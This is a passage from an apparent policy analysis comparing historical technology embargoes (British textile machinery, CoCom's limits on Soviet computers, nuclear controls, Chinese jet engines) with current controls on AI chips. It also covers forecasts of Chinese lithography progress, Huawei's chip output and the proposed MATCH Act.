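French employers recruited British workers too. The historian J. R. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. Even so, when the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud visited Wales in 1817, after two decades of war, British ironmaking was perhaps 35 years ahead of French. Dufaud hired about 50 British workers. He later told a government inquiry that Frenchmen who had taken up the work in their twenties were still less skilled than the British, but that their children would be just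 as good.

British experts disagreed about how much a foreigner could learn from documents. In parliamentary hearings in 1824 and 1825, London engineers led by Henry Maudslay thought the French could copy the latest machines from drawings in encyclopedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model would not be enough and a copyist would need a full-size machine. Jeremy thinks Maudslay overrated his foreign rivals, who did not yet have the precision metal-cutting tools he had developed.

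Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept its controls on machinery until 1843. Between those years, a British mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that was illegal to ship there without a license. Jeremy finds the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce. The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in *On the Exportation of Machinery* (1832) that the ban sacrificed the people who made machines to the people who used them, and Nvidia could make a similar argument about chip export controls today.

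### CoCom and Soviet computers

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. They negotiated lists of restricted items in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and was based on an informal agreement. The lists included computers, software, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines.

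In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The machines came in different sizes but could all run the same programs. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, points out that the family was attractive to copy because a country that built compatible machines could use software that IBM's customers had already written. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR*, the Soviet Union announced its version, the Ryad series, in 1967 and shared the work with its East European allies. Time magazine reported that the project began when KGB agents evidently took a System/360 from West Germany.

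Moscow hoped to save time and money by copying IBM's computers, but a declassified American memo, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, describes the project as at least three years behind schedule. The first Ryads went into production around 1972. By then IBM had been delivering the originals for seven years and had brought out their successor, the System/370. Soviet planners wanted 35,000 Ryads in operation by 1980, but the bloc built only about 15,000 over the whole life of the project.

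The plan could not close the gap, because a country that waits for each new product and then takes seven years to copy it will always be seven years behind, however good its copies are.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", attributes much of the lag to the Soviet system. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, often by sacrificing quality, and gained little by taking risks on new technology. Design institutes worked apart from the factories, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before a factory could make it. Officials also feared that people would use computers against the government. A lack of good computers also slowed Soviet engineers' adoption of computer-aided design, which helped to perpetuate the lag. Some people expect an American lead in AI to compound in a similar way, but faster.

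These other causes make it hard to say how much CoCom contributed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, Texas National Security Review) collects the main estimates. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later used documents from a KGB insider to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. The two estimates for the 1970s are far apart. The department also wanted stricter controls, so it had a reason to show that Soviet theft was doing great damage.

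### Why CoCom weakened

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a short list of militarily important goods. During the détente of the 1970s, governments asked for exceptions, eventually thousands a year. The United States was among those that asked most often, and the others followed its example.

Meanwhile, the list of restricted exports grew. American officials began to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, though know-how is harder to sort into military and civilian. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. By then, about 1,000 KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. When the United States tried to make European companies obey its sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline, their governments told them to ignore the sanctions and fulfill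 their contracts.

In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make much quieter submarine propellers. The submarines became far harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar machines.

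Soviet technology trailed American technology for decades, yet the Soviet Union was a serious military threat the whole time. A country does not need the best computers to build a quiet submarine or an accurate missile. Lind and Mastanduno warn that China could likewise stay dangerous without ever catching up in chips, by stockpiling, stealing and adapting what it can get.

They also argue that China is harder to embargo than the Soviet Union was. CoCom's members did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China, as they did from the Soviet Union. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, so Chinese companies have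 months to stockpile before each ally acts.

The largest difference between the Soviet Union and China may be what each could do with foreign technology once it had it. Managers at one Soviet chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise. Chinese companies have used foreign solar and battery technology to build industries that now supply about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries.

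This argument weakens CoCom as a precedent for either side. If the Soviet Union lagged mainly because of its economy, its lag is poor evidence that embargoes work. The leaks are not good evidence that embargoes fail either, because the Soviet Union stole a great deal of technology and still did not catch up.

### Nuclear weapons

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Almost every other country has promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Since India's first test in 1974, the main suppliers have coordinated their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

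Denial by itself has never stopped a great power from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. China lost Soviet help in 1959 and 1960, when the two countries fell out. It was very poor and neither superpower would assist it, but it tested a bomb in 1964. Weaker states have also succeeded. Pakistan built its weapons with the help of centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 despite sanctions.

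Most countries without nuclear weapons never made a determined attempt to get them. Japan and Germany could have built them decades ago, but they have American protection, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them build nuclear power stations. Export controls helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did these reasons not to want them. China has no comparable reason to go without advanced AI, which it wants for both its economy and its military.

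Another difference between nuclear weapons and chips is that a country has to succeed only once with nuclear weapons. A bomb built to a 1945 design can still destroy a city, so a country that has built one has most of what it wanted, even if other countries' bombs are better. An AI chip maker that matches this year's best chip falls behind again when the next one comes out.

### Jet engines and tacit knowledge

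Despite money, spies and foreign help, China has spent decades behind in jet engines. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli try to explain this by comparing it with an earlier case in which copying was quick.

In 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all existing ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had neglected research on turbines and long-range gunnery. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years, some of them better armored. Krupp, the German steelmaker, could apply its experience with steel, and the chemical industry supplied better propellants.

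China set out in the late 1990s to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft. It also obtained an older stealth aircraft, an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian engineers taught Chinese workers to assemble modern fighters. When China put its J-20 into service in 2017, the plane was easier to detect than the F-22 and had older, underpowered engines. China had spent about $22 billion on military engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know why.

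The Gillis attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each part can interfere with others in unforeseen ways. Engineers find and fix these problems by building, testing and adjusting, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and cannot fully write down. A machinist may know that one design is easier to make than another without being able to say why. The Gillis cite former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors, who said that knowledge that cannot be written down is hard to steal.

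Such knowledge is also spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a tiny part of what the whole group knew. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that experience takes a long time to build up, however badly a government wants it. He was answering the usual objection he hears, that a determined government will find a way.

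A country can forget how to make something it invented. When the United States needed more of a secret nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Making it again took about ten years and more than $90 million.

The Gillis' evidence on China ends in early 2019, and some of it is weak. For example, they judge the J-20's radar software from reports of trouble with its flight controls. By 2021 China was fitting J-20s with improved engines of its own, and in 2023 one reportedly flew with the engine originally planned for it, 18 years after the F-22 entered service. China's first fighter engine comparable to the American engines of the mid-1970s had come into regular use around 2010, a lag of about 35 years. The lag therefore seems to have shrunk, but slowly. The option of buying Russian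 engines may have prolonged it, as one would expect from the substitution argument.

The quiet Soviet propellers fit the theory less well. According to Gilli and Gilli, an American spy ring had told the Soviet navy how to make such propellers, but Soviet machines were not precise enough. The shipyard succeeded once Toshiba and Kongsberg supplied better machines. It had lacked a tool, which an embargo can withhold. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a response to the Gillis, argues that governments impose export controls because the technical barriers are not high enough on their own.

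### What the lasting gaps had in common

| Case | Who denied what | How long the gap lasted | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery | Britain banned the emigration of artisans until 1824 and restricted machine exports until 1843 | About 20 years for water-powered spinning in the United States | Emigrants carried the skills abroad |
| Soviet computers | CoCom's members restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994 | Over 40 years; the bloc never caught up | Central planning and reliance on copying preserved it, probably with help from the embargo |
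| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear powers and other suppliers restrict materials and equipment | 4 years for the Soviet Union, 19 for China; most countries still have none | Determined states built their own; treaties and alliances gave others reasons not to |
| Chinese fighter engines | The United States and Europe withheld military technology after 1989, but Russia sold engines | About 35 years for one generation, nearly 20 for the next | Tacit knowledge preserved it; long practice is narrowing it |

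**Few suppliers.** Britain had thousands of workers who understood its textile machines, and any of them could leave the country. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods, compared with one to three at many steps of chipmaking. AI chips therefore meet this condition better than any of the historical cases, but AI models do not meet it, because several companies in the United States and China make good ones, some of them open-weight.

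Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit knowledge, especially in lithography machines, where ASML spent decades making EUV work. But a chip factory can throw away its faulty chips and sell the rest, whereas even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, as The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out. China can therefore use an imperfect chipmaking process as long as it is willing to pay for the waste, and it can learn from every batch.

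Training a leading model also takes tacit knowledge, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who steals a copy can run it immediately on suitable chips without knowing how it was trained. Someone who steals an engine will still have trouble making a second one. The Gillis' argument therefore gives little reason to expect a lasting lead in models.

**A fast-moving frontier.** The faster a technology improves, the further behind a given delay puts a follower. If the technology improves by a factor of *g* each year, a follower who is *L* years behind has a product that is *g*^*L* times worse. An engine that improves by 1% a year is only about 22% better after twenty years. If computers double in power every two years, a seven-year lag like the Ryad's leaves the follower with machines about one-eleventh as powerful. Chips and models both improve fast enough to meet this condition. But fast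 progress does not make the delay longer, and the delay in models is currently a matter of months.

The embargo on chips depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan staying united with the United States. They cooperate under American pressure and have much more trade to lose than CoCom's members had. Allies matter less for models because the best models are American. But there is hardly an embargo on models to enforce, since the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply.

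AI chips have few suppliers, a fast-moving frontier and a manufacturing process that relies on a great deal of tacit knowledge. These conditions all help a gap last, but the allies restricting chips are only partly united. For models, only the fast-moving frontier clearly helps. On this evidence, a gap in chips could last well over a decade, though China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using what it learns. A gap in models would probably last only as long as the chip shortage sustained it.

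### A fair test of the comparison

Four cases can't establish much, and people tend to choose cases whose outcomes suit their argument. In a fairer test, researchers would start with a long list of technologies that governments tried to withhold, including forgotten ones. They would score each on suppliers, tacit knowledge, speed of progress and allied unity as these stood when the embargo began, before looking up how long the gap lasted.

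They would also need to estimate what would have happened without an embargo. The Soviet Union lagged in cars and household appliances, most of which the West was willing to sell it. If the lag in those goods was as long as the lag in computers, CoCom added little to the computer lag. For China, civilian airliner engines are a useful comparison. Western companies have sold China these engines for decades, apart from a short American halt in 2025, and that year China's C919 airliner still depended on them. If China catches up more slowly in airliner engines than in the chipmaking machines it cannot buy, the embargo is probably speeding up its progress on those machines.

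The measure should be the number of years between the leader's first mass production of a product and the follower's mass production of an equal one at a tolerable cost. Prototypes and air-show appearances would not count. The Gillis expect copying to keep getting harder, so the interval should stay the same or grow with each generation of chips. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to weaken as China adapts, so the interval should shrink.

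## Whether China can make its own advanced AI chips

China already makes AI chips, but with foreign machines. SMIC prints Huawei's processors at 7 nanometers on lithography machines bought from ASML. TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometer chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2018, and eight years later no Chinese factory is known to have mass-produced them on Chinese lithography machines. Whether the compute gap can last for decades depends a great deal on when one does.

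### Why lithography is the narrowest point

Chinese toolmakers have made much progress in most of the other steps. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may work more slowly. In lithography, ASML had 98.7% of the market even for immersion DUV machines in 2024. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers, which a Chinese rival also has to replace.

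The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens. The narrowest line it can print in a row of evenly spaced lines is

*k* × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor *k* depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometers, and the lines can repeat no more often than every 72. Most EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometers. The finest lines on a 7-nanometer chip repeat every 30 to 40 nanometers. EUV can print them in one go and immersion DUV cannot.

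Chipmakers get around the limit with multipatterning. In one version, they split a dense pattern between two masks, print and etch half of the lines, and then print the other half in the spaces between them. In another, they print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film in place of each one. Repeating the process doubles the number of lines again.

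Each extra round takes machine time, so a factory needs more machines to make the same number of chips. The rounds also have to line up to within a few nanometers, and every extra step can ruin a chip. If 99% of chips survive each step, 30 extra steps leave 74% working.

Defects reduce the share of working chips most when the chips are large, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of Huawei's small phone processors working would leave only 12% of chips working at the size of the largest AI processors. This is probably why Huawei switched to smaller pieces of silicon in 2026. Its previous AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, while the new Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise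 the share of working pieces from about 18% to 35%.

### A forecast from ASML's history

In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate, estimated when Chinese machines would enter large-scale commercial use. It covers immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometer chips and EUV machines that can make 5-nanometer chips. It does not count prototypes, which can come years before commercial production. ASML had EUV machines that could pass as pre-commercial from 2006, but its customers did not start commercial production on EUV until 2019.

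The forecasters used two methods. In the industry-level method, they started with the year China started and added the time the world's chip industry needed to get from early development to commercial use. In the product-level method, they matched China's best machine to the ASML machine it most resembles and added the time it took to get from that ASML machine to commercial use. SMEE, in the table, is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, for many years China's leading lithography company.

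| Machine and method | Time needed elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry-level | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| | 27 years, from ASML's first commercial DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first comparable machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product-level | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | Prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
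| | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's production (2018) | Prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry-level | 23 years, from a research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| | The same 23 years | Start of serious development, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product-level | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machine of 2008 to 2020 | Prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
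| | 14 years, from the machine of 2006 to 2020 | Prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

All eight results are based on the history of one company and its customers. The ranges show how much the answer depends on the dates the forecasters picked, and the true uncertainty is wider. AI Futures Project presents the results as starting points that should be adjusted using other evidence.

Past events offer a partial check on the industry-level method. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 13 years after its first commercial DUV machine. SMEE reached the DUV stage in 2011, so the same interval would put China's first immersion machine in 2024. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine, though it was made by Yuliangsheng, a younger company with links to Huawei, rather than by SMEE. China has therefore moved through these stages at about ASML's pace,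 some 20 years behind.

ASML's pace may still be a poor guide to China's in the next stage. In 2007 nobody was ready to make 7-nanometer chips, so ASML had no customer for a machine that could print them. Chinese factories want such machines now. SMIC also already knows how to make 7-nanometer chips on ASML's machines, whereas TSMC had to work that out for the first time.

Others have given shorter estimates. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His prediction is compatible with the longer forecast, since ASML's own EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years.

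### What could change the pace

Chinese engineers know which approach to EUV worked. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its light source before it switched to tin droplets, so they can start with tin. China has also hacked ASML several times and hired its former employees. The hiring matters more if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. People in China's government-backed EUV project told Reuters in 2025 that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The project also has about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components, and they get a bonus for each success.

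Money is less of a problem for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers had to see a likely profit before they invested. China's national chip fund has named lithography as a target for its third phase. Chinese factories could want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while early demand for ASML's machines was in the tens.

AI could help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and with simulations that replace some physical tests. AI Futures Project considers this a large source of uncertainty. ASML could also use this help, so the Chinese machines could arrive sooner without being any closer to ASML's newest.

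Most of the obstacles to making lithography machines appear after a machine first works. A toolmaker improves its machine by watching it process real wafers continuously in a factory whose engineers can tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step. TSMC gave ASML this kind of help, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have avoided domestic lithography machines. SMEE has sold almost none of its 90-nanometer machines since its 2011 prototype, and a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine."

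The supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that the machines print on, is another weak point. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the kind that immersion DUV needs, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A factory equipped with Chinese machines could still stop if Japan withheld the coating.

China's advantages therefore help most with designing a machine, rather than running one profitably, where its disadvantages matter most. By the substitution argument, export controls may help China most at that second stage, because they keep SMIC from buying from ASML instead.

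### The machines reported since June

A month after the forecast, several outlets reported that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. James's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026) says the company will make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and that the first will go to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and to CXMT, China's largest memory maker. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

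The forecast was about large-scale use at 7 nanometers, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news about Aishengna's machines as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The same article says that immersion machines print 28-nanometer-class features in a single exposure and reach 7 nanometers only through multipatterning. Nobody has reported 7-nanometer chips from Aishengna's machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move toward "limited commercial deployment."

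At 20 machines a year, Aishengna's output would also be small. James (2026) points out in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that ASML makes roughly 130 comparable machines a year. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and Aishengna would need nine years to make that many.

The news moves the forecast a little. AI Futures Project had expected a Chinese machine comparable to ASML's 2009 model to reach mass production in 2027. If Aishengna's machine is that good and arrives in 2026, the product-level range moves one year earlier, to 2032–2035. If it is worse, the range may not move at all. The news would refute the forecast only if Chinese factories were making 7-nanometer chips in large numbers on such machines before about 2030.

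China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government's project had built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers. The prototype could produce some EUV light, but by August 2026 it had made no working chips. A Chinese demonstration in October 2026 covered only the light source, which is one part of a lithography machine. ASML took 12 to 14 years to go from demonstration machines, which already had a light source, to 5-nanometer production at TSMC.

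### What China makes now

Until China has its own lithography machines, its chip output depends on the ones it has imported. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC has been trying to develop a 5-nanometer process, but apparently too few of the chips work to make it worthwhile.

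The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind in chip performance. Nvidia's current B300 is rated nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. In practice the difference is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

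The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is smaller when measured per dollar. Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, so the B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. Per dollar, the two are about equal in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write an answer, so Huawei's chips are better suited to that work than their raw speed suggests.

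Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, puts the ratio at roughly 25 to 1. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips around the world because Chinese buyers want more than it can make.

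Memory is currently the tightest limit. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest will use foreign HBM stockpiled before the American controls of December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on CXMT and smuggled HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

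If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would be even further ahead than 25 to 1. Epoch AI splits that larger ratio into two parts, which multiply:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

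CXMT's growth removes most of the memory shortage, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. By 2028, Huawei is again limited by the processors SMIC can make with its lithography machines.

These estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled supply from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. Huawei also presented a faster version of its roadmap in September 2026. But even at the end of Epoch AI's error ranges that favors Huawei, the company makes only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, it would stay below 5% through 2028.

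### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite pictures provide evidence beyond sales figures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three showed signs of operating, such as vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades.

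They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

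The ratio of 14 to 1 corresponds to a gap of about 27 months. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, and a factor of 14 is a little under four doublings. The record in August 2024, 27 months before the Horinger study, was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which fits this estimate.

This bears most directly on the argument by Harithas at CSIS that a country's largest cluster matters more than its national total. It does not measure the national compute gap, because China may spread its chips over more sites. Harithas thought China might keep up for a while, but at Horinger, at least, it has not.

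### The MATCH Act

Chinese factories will need ASML's help for as long as they depend on its machines. The United States does not allow its own companies to service machines in China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow theirs to. A bill before Congress, announced in April, would try to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from doing this work (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026).

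As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *MATCH Act* (2026) would cover all immersion DUV machines, including the older models that China can still buy. It would give allies 150 days to stop selling them to China and to stop servicing machines in listed factories, including all of SMIC's, CXMT's and Huawei's. The U.S. government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still did not comply, the U.S. government would claim authority over the machines because they contain American technology. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

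The ban on servicing could matter more than the ban on sales. ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without these staff, all the machines would stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would come to a sudden halt. Most of the service engineers are Chinese, and the factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The lasers in DUV machines wear out and usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. But a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorized vendors sell copies of many parts. ChinaTalk still thinks China could lose advanced chipmaking for some years if the lithography machines did fail.

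The act would also push SMIC to make serious use of Aishengna's machines, which would give Chinese lithography the practice on real wafers it most lacks. Whether the act would still benefit Washington on balance depends on timing. The House text expires five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the controls would lapse in early 2032, the earliest year in the forecast for Chinese immersion DUV. The act would make those five years much harder for China, but Congress would then have to decide whether to renew the controls, perhaps when Chinese machines were about to enter volume production.

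The bill may not pass soon. Its supporters have attached it to the annual defense bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch government also opposes the proposal. As of December 9, a vote could come that week, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The investment firm Morningstar estimated that the proposal threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, but thought the company could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere.

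### If the frontier moves, or slows down

If AI Futures Project's forecast is about right, China will be making 7-nanometer chips in volume with its own immersion machines around 2035, some 17 years after TSMC, and 5-nanometer chips with its own EUV machines around 2040, 20 years after TSMC. Reaching today's frontier by then would end China's dependence on ASML but not the compute gap, because American companies would be using whatever ASML and TSMC had developed in the meantime.

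Building its own chipmaking machines would still be a big change for China, because it could then build as many factories as it could pay for, and no foreign government could stop it. It could partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and it has the electricity to run them.

How much the remaining lag matters depends on how fast chips improve. A lag of four years and a nearly sevenfold difference in speed imply that the best chips have been getting about 60% faster each year. If that rate fell to 10%, a four-year lag would leave Huawei's chips only about a third slower than the best. A slowdown would therefore help China considerably, even if its engineers worked no faster.

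Part of this slowdown may have begun. Epoch AI's figures imply that the TSMC process due in 2028 will fit only somewhat more transistors into each layer than today's. So most of Nvidia's gains will have to come from design, putting more silicon into each package, and stacking one layer of processor on another. China is stronger in packaging than in lithography. Its companies have decades of packaging experience, and the export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond layers together.

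Huawei plans to use this in a technique it calls LogicFolding, which would stack two layers of 5-nanometer-class circuits to match the density of a single 1.4-nanometer layer by 2031. Its 2026 phone processor already has a partly stacked design. AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and are larger, which makes it less likely that both layers will be free of defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of the stacked phone processors would work, but only about 1% of stacks the size of the largest AI chips would. Huawei does not expect to sell a stacked AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia.

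A slowdown alone would not fix the shortage of chips. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much that year, even if its output had not grown since 2028. If Nvidia's output then stayed flat and Huawei's doubled every year, Huawei would catch up in under three years. But catching up that way would require far more lithography machines than Aishengna plans to build.

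### What would settle it

New machines and prototypes will keep making headlines, but AI Futures Project advises readers not to pay them too much attention, since what happens inside factories is better evidence of China's ability to make advanced chips.

| What to watch | Evidence that China is catching up faster | Evidence that the gap will last |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV | SMIC makes 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese machines by 2030 | Chinese machines still do only the less demanding layers in the mid-2030s |
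| Huawei's output after the foreign HBM runs out | It keeps growing in 2027 and 2028 on Chinese memory | It falls in 2027, or grows only with smuggled memory |
| Stacked AI chips | Huawei sells them in large numbers by 2031 | Most stacks fail, or only phones use them |
| Chinese EUV | A machine made of Chinese parts prints working chips before 2030 | The prototype still depends on salvaged ASML parts |

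The memory figures will come first. Progress in lithography will take longer to judge, but 2030, when China's current five-year plan ends, offers an early test. Senior Chinese academics and chip executives have proposed that by then China should have stable production at 14 nanometers and a trial line at 7 nanometers that uses only domestic equipment. If SMIC meets that target, large-scale production at 7 nanometers could follow in the early 2030s, near the early end of the forecast. For EUV, the time to commercial production should be counted from the first working chip. ASML's customers took about a decade after its first full prototype in 2010 to start selling 5-nanometer chips.

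## How much computing power gets past the controls

Chinese factories supply only part of the compute that Chinese companies use. The companies get the rest from foreign chips in three ways. Nvidia and AMD sell China some chips legally, now mostly under license. Other chips enter China in violation of the controls, usually after a company in a third country has bought them, which officials call diversion. Chinese companies also use remote access, renting chips that stay abroad.

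### Legal sales

Nvidia's H20 was the main AI chip sold legally to China until April 2025. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which together had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

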